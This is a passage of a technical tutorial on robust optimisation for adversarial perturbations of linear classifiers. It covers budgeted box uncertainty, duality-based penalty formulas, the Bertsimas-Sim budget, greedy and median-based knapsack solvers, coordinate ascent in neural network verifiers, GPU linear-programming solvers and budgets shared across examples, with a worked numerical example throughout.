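Suppose moving feature j by one unit in the harmful direction costs a_j, so the budget requires Σ_j a_j t_j ≤ B. The only change in the derivation is that a_j λ replaces λ in the bracket for feature j:

P(w) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ Bλ + Σ_j r_j max(|w_j| − a_j λ, 0) ].

Now λ is the drop in margin per unit of budget, and the adversary ranks features by |w_j|/a_j. If feature 1 uses 4 units of budget per unit moved and the others use 1, the ratios are 0.75, 2, 1 and 0.5. With B = 1, the adversary moves feature 2 by its full 0.7 and spends the remaining 0.3 on feature 3. This lowers the margin by 1.7, and λ = 1 gives the same value in the dual. The smallest margin is −0.3 and the hinge loss is 1.3, so raising a_1 to 4 removes almost half of the worst-case loss. A feature with a_j = 0 contributes its full r_j |w_j| for every λ.

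Without a box, the formula reduces to B times the largest |w_j|/a_j. This is a special case of a theorem included in the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011). If the limit is ‖Mδ‖ ≤ B for some invertible matrix M, the penalty is B times the dual norm of (Mᵀ)⁻¹w. Taking M to be the diagonal matrix with entries a_j and using the 1-norm gives the formula without a box.

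The survey also covers sets defined by any list of linear inequalities, which can include linear dependencies between features. Suppose that features 1 and 2 of the running example are shares of a fixed total, so that δ_1 + δ_2 = 0. The multiplier ν for an equality can take either sign. Since ν(δ_1 + δ_2) is zero for every allowed perturbation, we can add it to the drop in the margin without changing the drop. With ν = 0.5, this replaces the first two weights, 3 and −2, by 2.5 and −2.5. With all costs back at 1 and B = 1, the one-example formula for the new weights gives a penalty of 2.5 at λ = 2.5. The adversary achieves this penalty by lowering feature 1 by 0.5 and raising feature 2 by 0.5. The equality constraint reduces the penalty from 2.8 to 2.5.

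### Where the construction comes from

This way of combining a box and a budget comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must remain feasible when some of the data are uncertain. That setting usually has no attacker. A planner might need Σ_j a_j x_j ≤ b to hold for a decision x, knowing only that each coefficient a_j lies within some distance â_j of its nominal value. (Here the a_j are uncertain data, not costs.) In classification, the weights correspond to the decision, the features to the uncertain coefficients, and the reaches to the distances â_j.

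In the early 1970s Soyster proposed protecting against every coefficient taking its worst value, which is the box without a budget. In *The Price of Robustness* (preprint 2001, journal version 2004), Bertsimas and Sim object that this gives up too much of the objective. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and others had already proposed a less conservative approach based on ellipsoids, but it turns a linear problem into a nonlinear one. Bertsimas and Sim wanted to keep the problem linear, which also makes it practical to add integer variables.

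Bertsimas and Sim use a budget Γ, which we will call k, to limit how many coefficients can change. For a whole number k, the "protection function" is the largest sum of k of the products â_j |x_j|. If k has a fractional part, one more coefficient can move by that fraction of its range. They compute the protection function with the linear program already described for a limit on the number of changed features.

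In the notation of the classifier, moving a feature by its full reach costs one unit, so its cost per unit of distance is 1/r_j. The penalty formula becomes

P(w) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ kλ + Σ_j max(r_j |w_j| − λ, 0) ].

In the running example, the products r_j |w_j| are 2.4, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.2. For k = 1.5, the adversary takes all of the first and half of the second, for a drop of 3.1. The dual value at λ = 1.4 is also 3.1.

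The planner still has to choose x, and here the dual does something that the primal cannot. Bertsimas and Sim replace the uncertain constraint by

Σ_j ā_j x_j + kλ + Σ_j μ_j ≤ b, with λ + μ_j ≥ â_j |x_j| for every j, and λ and all μ_j non-negative,

where ā_j is the nominal coefficient. There is no minimisation sign in this version, and it doesn't need one. If any multipliers satisfy the inequality, weak duality guarantees that the worst case does too, and if the worst case satisfies it, strong duality guarantees that such multipliers exist. A solver can therefore look for x, λ and the μ_j together, in one linear program. (Two linear inequalities take care of each absolute value.) The same step lets a learner place the penalty inside a training problem.

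### The probability bound

Bertsimas and Sim also ask what happens when more than k coefficients change. They assume that the deviations are independent, that each has a symmetric distribution around zero, and that none leaves its range. Under these assumptions, with n uncertain coefficients, the probability that a robust decision violates the constraint is at most exp(−k²/(2n)). They also prove a sharper bound, which is the best possible of its kind and is close to 1 − Φ((k − 1)/√n) for large n, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To keep the probability below 1%, the two bounds require these budgets:

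| Uncertain coefficients | k from the simple bound | k from the sharper bound | Sharper k as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

The required budget grows roughly with the square root of n, because independent deviations in many coefficients tend to cancel. Bertsimas and Sim tested this on a knapsack problem with 200 items whose weights could be off by 10%. At k = 36.8, where the bound on the probability of exceeding the weight limit is 0.57%, the best value fell by 1.54%. Protecting against the full box lowered it by 5.5%. A smaller budget helps much less when each constraint has few uncertain coefficients. In a standard test problem with at most 29 per constraint, full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%, and accepting a violation probability of about 2%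 only reduced this to 6.90%.

None of these probabilities applies to an adversary. An attacker who knows the weights chooses all the changes together and pushes each in the harmful direction, so the changes are neither independent nor symmetric. If the attacker can make more than k changes, the 1% is meaningless. The deterministic guarantee that nothing within the budget can cause a larger drop than P(w) still holds, but the budget has to be based on the resources an attack requires.

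Even for ordinary noise, independence is a strong assumption. Bertsimas and Sim give a version for coefficients that share a few sources of error, such as asset returns that depend on the same market factors. The budget then applies to the sources, and n in the sharper bound becomes the number of sources, so with five sources the planner again needs full protection.

A portfolio example in the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues shows that the budget set can also keep results stable when the data change slightly. They chose among ten assets using 300 months of returns. On the original data, the budget set tended to produce overly cautious portfolios compared with two other robust methods and an exact probabilistic model. When they randomly changed each return by up to 2%, the budget set's results hardly changed, while one of the robust methods beat the exact model's portfolios in every case.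 They report only one random trial but describe it as typical.

### Squared loss and other losses

The penalty formula assumes that the loss never increases with the margin. In regression this fails, since a prediction can be wrong in either direction. Let y now be a number to predict and e = w·x + b − y the error on the clean input. Write U for the largest rise in the score that the adversary can cause and D for the largest fall. The error can then take any value from e − D to e + U, and its square is largest at one of the two ends:

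worst-case squared loss = max( (e + U)², (e − D)² ).

The one-example formula gives both U and D, but each has its own reaches and its own λ, because how far the score can rise generally differs from how far it can fall.

If a norm ball is the only limit, U and D both equal ε‖w‖∗. The adversary can then follow the sign of the error, as described earlier, and the worst-case loss is (|e| + ε‖w‖∗)². *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) studies training with this dual-norm form and compares it with methods such as the lasso and ridge regression.

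With a box, the sign of the error does not always give the worst direction to push the score. Suppose the running example is a regression with a target of 1.0. The score is 1.4, so the error is 0.4. With B = 1, the adversary can lower the score by D = 2.8 but raise it by only U = 1.5, since features 1 and 3 are already near the top of their range. Raising the score, as the norm-ball rule prescribes for a positive error, gives a squared loss of 1.9² = 3.61. Lowering it past the target gives 2.4² = 5.76. So a program that applies the norm-ball rule and then respects the box underestimates the worst case. One that ignores the box gets 3.4² = 11.56, a valid bound but about twice the true value. Here the sign rule picks the right direction only if the error is negative or at least (D − U)/2 = 0.65.

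The argument about the two ends works for any convex function of the score, including the absolute error and losses that penalise overestimates more than underestimates. The argument uses only U and D, and upper bounds on both give an upper bound on the loss.

Such simple formulas are rarer when the perturbation enters the loss less conveniently. Maurya and colleagues find closed forms for completing a matrix with missing entries under squared loss. For graphical models, which describe dependencies between variables, a Euclidean budget reduces the problem to a search over one dual variable, much like λ, while a limit on each entry leads to a semidefinite program, a harder kind of convex problem. For two-layer networks, they write the adversary's objective as a difference of two convex functions and use an iterative method that they describe as globally optimal. Such methods generally guarantee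 only a stationary point, so it is safer to treat the result as an attack, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### Deriving the penalty automatically

The algebra is routine, but it is easy to get a sign wrong or leave out a multiplier. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* tests how often language models do it correctly. Each task is a linear program whose uncertain coefficients lie in a box, a box with a Bertsimas-Sim budget, or a general polyhedron. The model must write an equivalent problem with no uncertainty. A stronger model turns the answer into code, and the answer counts as correct if the solver's optimal value matches a reference value.

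The main experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model from spring 2026. The table gives its average accuracy over three runs. The random set has 64 problems with two to five variables. The hard set has 32 problems built around the model's known weaknesses, all with polyhedral uncertainty. The large set has 32 problems with six or seven variables.

| Help given to the model | Random | Hard | Large |
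|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 70.8% | 76.0% |
| Maximum reasoning effort | 90.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Rules written by experts | 92.7% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| Memory learned from failures | 97.4% | 94.8% | 85.4% |

The learned memory consists of eight short templates. Another model call wrote them after examining failed attempts, and the system kept only those that passed tests on other problems. Two are the budget counterpart of Bertsimas and Sim, one for each direction of the inequality. The templates also helped models that hadn't helped write them, raising GPT-5.4's score from 90.6% to 96.9% on the random set. The gain was much smaller, from 89.6% to 90.6%, when each source of uncertainty affected several coefficients, a case the templates don't cover.

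A correct optimal value doesn't guarantee that the mathematics behind it is correct. Three experts read all 64 of the unaided model's answers from one run on the random set and found wrong mathematics in 3 of the 58 with the correct optimal value. With the memory, all 62 answers with the correct value were sound.

In the running example, suppose a derivation leaves out the box constraint. At B = 0.5, it still gives the correct penalty of 1.5 because the adversary doesn't reach the edge of the box. At B = 1, it gives 3.0 instead of 2.8, so testing only at the smaller budget would miss the mistake.

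In *RobustOPT*, a follow-up by largely the same group, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) check for such errors by comparing the two problems at chosen decisions, which need not be optimal. They fix the decision, let the generated program choose only its multipliers, and compare its objective value with a separate calculation of the worst case. A disagreement at any decision proves the derivation wrong, but there may still be errors at decisions they didn't test. With a newer DeepSeek model, their system solved all 40 tasks that came with complete information, though it had up to three attempts at each and could use the error reports. Jin and colleagues warn against comparing their success rates with the earlier ones because the tests differ.

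They also describe an implementation error that can occur even when the mathematics is right. New variables in Gurobi are non-negative by default, but the multiplier on an equality can have either sign. In the example with two linked features, writing the equality with the opposite sign would require ν = −0.5. If the program didn't allow negative values, it would return ν = 0 and a penalty of 2.8 instead of 2.5, which is still a valid bound but not an exact one.

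A formal proof of equivalence is sometimes possible. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) uses a language model to match the variables of two formulations, then a logic solver to search for a point that only one of them allows, or a pair of points that they rank differently. If the solver proves that neither exists, the formulations have the same best solutions. The method was correct on 149 of 150 pairs of nonlinear problems, including all 50 pairs that were not equivalent. The one failure came from an incomplete matching of variables. The method compares a new formulation with one that is already trusted, so the first derivation still needs its own proof.

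## Solving the linear program and reading its solution

Finding the best λ in the penalty formula takes little more work than sorting the features by weight, because the adversary's linear program is a continuous knapsack problem. In that problem, someone fills a sack of limited capacity with divisible materials, such as flour and gold dust, choosing how much of each to take to maximise the total value. The budget B is the capacity, the reach r_j is the stock of material j, and |w_j| is its value per unit. If the materials came in indivisible blocks instead, the problem would be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

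### The greedy algorithm

The solution is to take the most valuable material until it runs out, then the next most valuable, and so on until the sack is full. In the code below, g[j] stands for |w_j|.

```
greedy(g, r, B):
    t = all zeros;  left = B;  drop = 0;  lam = 0
    for j in features, largest g[j] first:
        t[j] = min(r[j], left)
        drop = drop + g[j] * t[j]
        left = left - t[j]
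        if left == 0:
            lam = g[j]
            stop the loop
    return t, drop, lam
```

Sorting n features takes time proportional to n log n, and the loop then makes one pass over them. In the running example with B = 1, the algorithm returns the drop of 2.8 and the λ = 2 found earlier. With unequal costs, the loop processes the features in decreasing order of |w_j|/a_j and moves feature j by the smaller of r_j and left/a_j.

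The dual gives a short proof that the greedy solution is optimal. Let k be the feature on which the budget runs out, and set λ = |w_k|. The dual value is then

B|w_k| + Σ r_j (|w_j| − |w_k|) = Σ r_j |w_j| + |w_k| (B − Σ r_j),

where each sum covers the features that come before k. The last bracket is the budget left over for feature k, so the right side is exactly the drop that the greedy solution achieves. An allowed perturbation and an upper bound that agree must both be optimal. If the budget never runs out, λ = 0 gives the same agreement.

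Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, solve the reverse problem of finding the smallest total change that flips a prediction without leaving the box. Their algorithm moves the features in the same order until the score has fallen far enough, then shortens the last move to remove any excess. In the running example, the margin is 1.4, and moving feature 1 by its full reach would lower it by 2.4, so a move of 1.4/3, or about 0.47, is enough. The answer is exact for linear classifiers. For other models they use a linear approximation, so the label may not change where the approximation predicts.

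### Finding the multiplier without a full sort

We can also search for λ directly. The dual value is piecewise linear in λ, with breakpoints at the weights |w_j|, and the slope of each piece is B minus the total reach of the features with |w_j| > λ. With B = 1, the slopes in the running example are −1.8, −1.4, −0.5, 0.2 and 1. The slope changes sign at λ = 2, so the minimum is there.

The best λ is therefore the smallest value for which the features with larger weights have a total reach of at most B. This is a weighted quantile, like the weighted median, and finding it does not require putting all the features in order:

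```
select(g, r, B):
    S = all features;  left = B;  drop = 0
    while S is not empty:
        p = a median of g over S
        H = features in S with g > p
        E = features in S with g == p
        if reach(H) > left:
            S = H
        else if reach(H) + reach(E) >= left:
            drop = drop + gain(H) + p * (left - reach(H))
            return drop, lam = p
        else:
            drop = drop + gain(H) + gain(E)
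            left = left - reach(H) - reach(E)
            S = features in S with g < p
    return drop, lam = 0
```

Here reach(H) is the sum of r[j] over H, and gain(H) is the sum of g[j] * r[j] over H. Every round discards at least half of the remaining features, so the rounds together process fewer than 2n features (at most n + n/2 + n/4 + …). Since finding a median takes linear time, the whole search does too.

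Linear-time methods are not always faster in practice. *Active Set Algorithm for Large-Scale Continuous Knapsack Problems* (2010) notes that median-based searches do a lot of work per step, and combines bisection with quadratic interpolation instead. A survey, *Algorithms for the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem* (2015), describes tests by Kiwiel on quadratic problems with 50,000 to 2 million variables. A search with exact medians was 14% slower on average than a method that fixes variables at their limits as it goes, though the median search's running time varied less. For a few thousand features, sorting is usually the simplest choice.

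### How the worst case depends on the budget

The greedy algorithm never looks at the budget when it orders the features, so one sort gives the answer for every B. In the running example the total reach used grows from 0.8 to 1.5, 2.4 and 2.8 as the algorithm finishes each feature:

| Budget B | Feature that uses extra budget | Slope λ | Drop at the end of the range | Smallest margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
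| 0 to 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| 0.8 to 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.8 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 | 3 | 1 | 4.7 | −3.3 |
| 2.4 to 2.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.9 | −3.5 |
| Above 2.8 | None | 0 | 4.9 | −3.5 |

The largest drop is a concave, piecewise linear function of B. For a fixed λ, the dual value is a straight line in B with slope λ, and the largest drop is the minimum of these lines. A minimum of lines is concave, and only finitely many lines matter because some optimal λ is always zero or one of the weights. The slope at B is the optimal λ. An attacker therefore gains less and less from each further unit of budget. In this example, the first 0.8 lowers the margin by 2.4, and the last 0.4 lowers it by only 0.2. The hinge loss is not concave over the whole range, because it stays at zero until the margin falls below 1, at a budget of about 0.13, and then starts to rise at a rate of 3 per unit.

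At a breakpoint, the slopes on either side differ. With B = 0.8, any λ from 2 to 3 is optimal, since a little more budget would lower the margin at a rate of 2 and a little less would raise it at a rate of 3. A solver returns only one of these multipliers, so a prediction based on it can be wrong even for a tiny increase in budget.

Equal weights cause a different ambiguity. If feature 3 had a weight of 2, the adversary with B = 1 could use the last 0.2 of its budget on feature 2, on feature 3 or on any mixture of the two. The penalty and λ would be the same in each case, but the perturbation would differ. Two programs that return different perturbations may both be right, so comparing their objective values is safer.

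The greedy solution moves at most one feature part of the way, even when there are ties, and every other feature either stays put or moves by its full reach. This is because some optimal solution of a linear program is a corner of the allowed set, and at a corner in n dimensions at least n constraints hold with equality. Only one of them can be the budget, so at least n − 1 features are at one end of their range. With m linear constraints besides the box, up to m features can move part of the way, by the same count.

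It follows that if every reach is 0 or 1 and B is a whole number, some worst perturbation changes each feature completely or not at all. The linear program therefore gives the exact worst case for yes-or-no features, even though it allows partial changes. Budgets nested inside other budgets can preserve this property. With other reaches or unequal costs, the program may overstate what an attacker can do if each feature must move by its full reach or not at all. In the running example with B = 1, the best such all-or-nothing attack moves feature 1 alone, for a drop of 2.4 instead of 2.8. The overstatement is always less than the full gain r_k |w_k| of the one partly moved feature, because leaving that feature alone gives an all-or-nothing attack within the budget.

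### A Euclidean budget with a box

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the problem is no longer a linear program, but it still comes down to one multiplier. The adversary has to

maximise Σ_j |w_j| t_j subject to Σ_j t_j² ≤ B² and 0 ≤ t_j ≤ r_j.

With a multiplier λ on the squared length, each feature separately maximises |w_j| t_j − λ t_j² within its own limits. The solution is t_j = min(s|w_j|, r_j), where s = 1/(2λ). All the features with non-zero weights and room to move start moving together, in proportion to their weights, and each stops when it reaches the edge of its box. As long as the whole box does not fit within the budget, it remains only to choose s so that

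Σ_j min(s² w_j², r_j²) = B².

Rauber and Bethge (2020) observed in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* that the left side is piecewise linear in s², so sorting the ratios r_j/|w_j| once gives s exactly. They wanted to add noise of a chosen length to images, and earlier code had found the scale by bisection. The same method works for other p-norms with finite p.

In the running example with B = 1.2, s would be about 0.318 without the box, and feature 1 would have to fall by 0.95, more than its reach of 0.8. Cutting that move to 0.8 and leaving the others alone gives a perturbation of length 1.08, which leaves some of the budget unused, and a drop of 4.07. The exact solution is s = 0.498, with moves of 0.8, 0.7, 0.498 and 0.249 and a drop of 4.42. This solution moves two features only part of the way, which the one-budget linear program would never require. The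 drop is still concave in B, but its graph is curved.

The reverse problem, finding the shortest perturbation that lowers the margin by a given amount, also needs only one multiplier. Hein and Andriushchenko solve it by sorting. The substitution t_j = |w_j| x_j turns the problem into the continuous quadratic knapsack problem that Liu, Xie and Yang (2026) study in *Dynamic-Threshold Algorithms for the Continuous Quadratic Knapsack Problem*. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of the threshold, which plays the role of s, and updates it after reading each number. In tests with up to ten million variables, its running time grew about linearly, and it was faster than seven other methods, including sorting and median search. Its worst-case time is quadratic, but Liu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this occurs only if some inputs are extremely close together relative to their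 overall range. They tested allocation and sensor-placement problems, so the ranking could differ on the weights of a classifier.

### Several constraints and coordinate ascent

With more than one linear constraint besides the box, no single ordering of the features is enough. Suppose that in the running example, with B = 1, features 1 and 2 together can change by at most 0.5. The best attack moves feature 1 by 0.5 and feature 3 by 0.5, for a drop of 2.0. With a multiplier ν on the new constraint, the dual is to minimise

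λ + 0.5ν + 0.8 max(3 − λ − ν, 0) + 0.7 max(2 − λ − ν, 0) + 0.9 max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.4 max(0.5 − λ, 0)

over non-negative λ and ν. If we hold one multiplier fixed, the expression is again convex and piecewise linear in the other, so the breakpoint search finds its best value. Coordinate ascent repeats this for each multiplier in turn. (The name fits when the dual maximises a lower bound on the margin. Here we minimise an upper bound on the drop, so it is really a descent.) Starting from zero, the order of the updates matters:

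| Update | Starting with λ | Bound on the drop | Starting with ν | Bound on the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | λ = 0, ν = 0 | 4.9 | λ = 0, ν = 0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | λ = 2 | 2.8 | ν = 3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | ν = 1 | 2.5 | λ = 0.5 | 2.45 |
| 3 | λ = 1 | 2.3 | ν = 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | ν = 2 | 2.0 | λ stays at 0.5 | 2.2 |

Any non-negative λ and ν are feasible in the dual, so every number in the bound columns is a valid upper bound on the drop, and we can stop as soon as one is good enough. The bound never gets worse, because each update sets one multiplier to its best value, which is at least as good as the old one.

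Coordinate ascent reaches the exact answer if it starts with λ, but gets stuck at 2.2 if it starts with ν. At λ = 0.5 and ν = 2.5, changing either multiplier alone makes the bound worse. Raising λ and lowering ν by the same amount would improve it at a rate of 0.4 per unit, but coordinate ascent changes only one multiplier at a time. This cannot happen with a smooth convex function, because if its slope is zero along every coordinate, it is zero in every direction. The dual here has creases where the maxima switch from one value to the other, and the method gets stuck on one of them.

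Dlask and Werner (2020), in *A Class of Linear Programs Solvable by Coordinate-Wise Minimization*, give an extreme example, the function max(x − 2y, y − 2x), which is unbounded below even though changing x or y alone increases it at every point with x = y. They also warn that equivalent ways of writing a problem can behave differently, as happens with the penalty for one budget. In the original dual, where λ and all the μ_j are separate variables, coordinate-wise minimization can start at λ = 0 and μ_j = |w_j| and never move. Lowering any μ_j would violate a constraint, and raising λ alone only increases the objective, so the bound stays at 4.9. Once we eliminate the μ_j, a single update of λ lowers the bound to 2.8.

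When an interval of values is equally good for one multiplier, the choice among them can also affect later progress. Werner and Průša (2019), in *Relative Interior Rule in Block-Coordinate Minimization*, recommend a value inside the interval rather than an endpoint, and prove that in a precise sense this is never worse than another choice. Dlask and Werner prove that, for one class of linear programs, any point where the method gets stuck under this rule is optimal. In the simplest case, each constraint in this class involves at most two variables, with coefficients of 1 or −1 and suitable right-hand sides. A budget over many features falls outside the class. The rule also would not have helped in the table above, because each update there has just one best value. The method may still come close to the optimum outside the class. On relaxations of 487 logic problems with some clauses of four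 or more terms, it ended 1.3% from the optimum on average.

### Clip-and-Verify

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use coordinate ascent inside a neural network verifier, which divides the possible inputs into many cases and needs fresh bounds on the network's neurons in each one. A typical subproblem is to minimise a linear function a·x + c over a box, given one further constraint g·x + h ≤ 0. The box has centre x̂ and half-widths ε_j. Their theorem says that, if any point of the box satisfies the constraint, the minimum equals

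max over β ≥ 0 of [ (a + βg)·x̂ − Σ_j |a_j + βg_j| ε_j + c + βh ].

The proof adds β times the constraint to the objective and minimises over the box, setting each coordinate to whichever end of its interval gives the smaller value. The result is concave and piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints at −a_j/g_j. Sorting the breakpoints and finding where the slope changes sign gives the exact answer in time proportional to n log n. Before doing this, the verifier can quickly check whether g·x̂ + h − Σ_j |g_j| ε_j is positive. If it is, no point of the box satisfies the constraint, and the verifier can discard the case.

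The adversary's problem with one budget is a special case. Let x be the vector of distances t, so the box runs from 0 to r_j, and set a_j = −|w_j|, g_j = 1, h = −B and c equal to the clean margin. The breakpoints are then the weights |w_j|. In the running example with B = 1, the theorem's formula at β = 2 gives 0.35 − 1.15 + 1.4 − 2 = −1.4, the smallest margin found earlier. For general constraints, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues prove the link with the knapsack problem by measuring how far each coordinate has moved across its box on a scale from 0 to 1. The breakpoints then match the ratios of value to weight that a greedy knapsack algorithm sorts.

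For several constraints, their algorithm makes one pass of coordinate ascent, updating each multiplier once. On one problem from ACAS Xu, a standard set of tests on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, they compared it with general solvers inside the same verifier. They measured the error against the exact optimum:

| Method | Time per round | Mean error of the bound | No valid bound returned |
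|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 | 0% |
| Gurobi, 1 simplex iteration | 2.08 s | 0.401 | 0% |
| Gurobi, 10 iterations | 2.47 s | 0.0007 | 0% |
| Gurobi, 20 iterations | 2.49 s | 0 | 0% |
| Gurobi, run to the optimum | 2.50 s | 0 | 0% |
| PDLP, 1 iteration | 2.23 s | Almost 0 when solved | 81% |
| PDLP, 20 iterations | 6.02 s | Almost 0 when solved | 38% |

Gurobi is a commercial solver, and PDLP is a Google solver that uses only simple gradient-like steps. Coordinate ascent was about 880 times faster than ten simplex iterations, with almost the same mean error. The averages cover 30 million solver calls. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues label the times both "per call" and "per round". Each time presumably covers a large batch, because 30 million separate calls at 2.47 seconds each would take more than two years.

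The comparison reflects overhead more than the mathematics of the two methods. Gurobi needed 2.08 seconds for one iteration and only 0.42 seconds more to reach the optimum, because it spent most of its time preparing each problem. Coordinate ascent skips that preparation and handles the problems in parallel on a graphics processor. Its speed advantage should be much smaller for a single large linear program.

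The order of the constraints also matters in their method. They suggest starting with the constraints closest to the centre of the box. On the ACAS Xu problem, this tightened about 4% of roughly 471 million bounds. The median gain among the tightened bounds was only 0.03%, though a few improved enormously.

Relaxed clipping, a variant that takes less computation, uses each constraint only to shrink the box. To find how far a coordinate can move, it sets the others to the values that leave it the most room. In the running example with B = 0.5, this cuts the reaches from (0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The bound on the drop falls from 4.9 to 3.2, still far above the true value of 1.5, because the smaller box again lets every feature move by its full reach at once.

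Solving the subproblems exactly didn't always save time in the full verifier. On a set of control problems, the more precise method cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million and the time from 115 to 84 seconds. On a set of problems from computer systems, it halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping took 1,194 seconds.

### General solvers on graphics processors

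Linear dependencies between features, or budgets shared by many examples, can produce thousands of constraints, and coordinate ascent may then stall far from the optimum. General solvers avoid that risk. The two traditional kinds, simplex and interior-point methods, factorise large matrices, which is hard to parallelise on a graphics card. PDLP and its successors instead use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which needs only matrix-vector products and clipping.

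For the one-budget problem, each step of this method first changes each t_j in proportion to |w_j| − λ and clips the result to the range from 0 to r_j. It then raises λ if the t_j sum to more than the budget, or lowers it if they sum to less, but never below zero. For stability, it computes the excess over the budget at 2t_new − t_old, a point slightly ahead of the latest one. Starting from zero in the running example, with B = 1 and step sizes of 0.2 for t and 1 for λ, the first step gives t = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) and λ = 1.6. The second gives t = (0.8, 0.48, 0.08, 0) and λ = 2.02.

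The moves now add up to 1.36, so t is not an allowed perturbation. Violations like this are why PDLP so often failed to return an answer under an iteration limit. The multiplier is still useful, because putting λ = 2.02 into the penalty formula gives a bound of 2.804, just above the true 2.8. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound this way, as long as every variable has finite limits. The failures in the *Clip-and-Verify* comparison therefore come from how the solver reports its results, and one extra calculation could avoid them.

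These solvers have improved quickly. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) follows the basic step with a weighted average of the new point and an earlier one, and restarts from the current point when progress slows. The solver's current version is 7 to 12 times faster than cuPDLP.jl, an earlier solver for graphics processors, on two standard collections of problems. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) rewrites the linear program so that one run can produce either a solution or a proof that none exists, which would catch the mistake of putting an input outside its own box. The method also has to project points onto cones built from the box, and each projection requires a search over one number. *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) spreads a single problem over several graphics processors. According to *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026), solvers of this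 kind now compete with commercial ones on large linear programs, but make little use of batching.

Batching matters because checking a model means solving a similar problem for each of many inputs. Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, solve many linear programs with the same constraint matrix together, which turns matrix-vector products into matrix-matrix products. On one test matrix, a batch of 512 took no longer to multiply than a batch of 32. On problems from neural network verification, their solver was 25.7 times faster on average than Gurobi solving the programs one after another. They note that Gurobi would be about as fast if it could use 26 processor cores with perfect parallelism. On most problems from a general collection, their solver was slower than a simplex method running on 28 cores and limited to 200 steps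 per problem. *B³-PWL* (2026) extends batching to programs with different matrices.

Approximate solutions need care when the result must be a guarantee. Blin and colleagues tighten the tolerance on the dual constraints to 10⁻⁸, loosen each bound by a small amount based on the tolerance, and ignore improvements of less than 10⁻⁴. For the adversary's problem, it is cleaner to evaluate the dual formula at the returned multipliers, which removes the solver's error from the guarantee and leaves only the rounding error of one short sum.

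## Budgets shared by many examples

An attacker with a fixed amount of money has to divide it among targets, and the noise in a data set is sometimes known only in total. A global budget Γ covers such cases by limiting the sum of the perturbations over all N examples:

maximise Σ_i φ(m_i(δ_i)) subject to Σ_i ‖δ_i‖ ≤ Γ, with every x_i + δ_i in its box,

where m_i(δ_i) is the margin of example i after its perturbation. (Budgets over the nodes of a graph have the same form.) Only the budget links the examples. If we attach a multiplier λ to it, the dual splits into one small problem per example:

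minimise over λ ≥ 0: λΓ + Σ_i max over δ_i of [ φ(m_i(δ_i)) − λ‖δ_i‖ ].

The same multiplier λ applies to every example in the data set, so the adversary alters an example only if doing so adds at least λ to the loss per unit of change. By weak duality, every λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the worst total loss.

With one example, we could find the smallest margin first and then apply the loss function φ. When several examples share a budget, their losses add up, and the shape of φ affects how the adversary divides the budget among them. This makes the problem harder, and sometimes the best dual value is no longer exact.

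### Norm regularisation as a global budget

Regularisation means adding a term to the training objective that grows with the weights, usually to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that a global budget without a box gives exactly such a term. Suppose the data are non-separable, which means that no linear classifier labels every training example correctly. Then for the hinge loss and any w and b,

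worst total loss = Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i) + Γ‖w‖∗,

where m_i is the clean margin. The right side is the objective of a norm-regularised support vector machine. The standard machine uses the squared Euclidean norm, which is equivalent up to a change in the coefficient. Bertsimas and Fertis found the linear case independently in the same year.

If the adversary gives example i a share B_i of the budget, that example's margin falls by at most B_i‖w‖∗. The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so the total loss over all examples rises by at most Γ‖w‖∗. The adversary can always reach this bound. Because the data are non-separable, some example has a margin of zero or less, whatever the weights. Its hinge loss rises one for one as its margin falls, so using the whole budget on it raises the total by exactly Γ‖w‖∗. Since this holds for every w and b, the robust problem and the regularised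 one have the same solutions.

The second half requires only an example with a margin of at most 1. Add a second point to the running example, (0.5, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4) with label +1, which has a margin of 0.5. Both points are on the correct side, but the second already has a hinge loss of 0.5. With Γ = 1 and no box, the worst-case total loss is therefore 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 3.5, which matches the formula.

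The formula fails when every margin is above 1. With only the first point, whose margin is 1.4, and Γ = 0.1, the regularised value is 0.3. The true worst loss is zero, since the adversary can lower the margin only to 1.1. For any data and any w, the exact value without a box is

Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i) + max( 0, Γ‖w‖∗ − max(0, smallest m_i − 1) ).

For separable data, this can change the solution as well as the value. If Γ is small enough, multiplying the weights and bias of a good separating classifier by a large number reduces the worst-case hinge loss to zero, so the robust problem does not penalise these large weights, while the regularised problem does. The theorem assumes non-separability because it rules this out for all weights at once.

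### Why one example can take the whole budget

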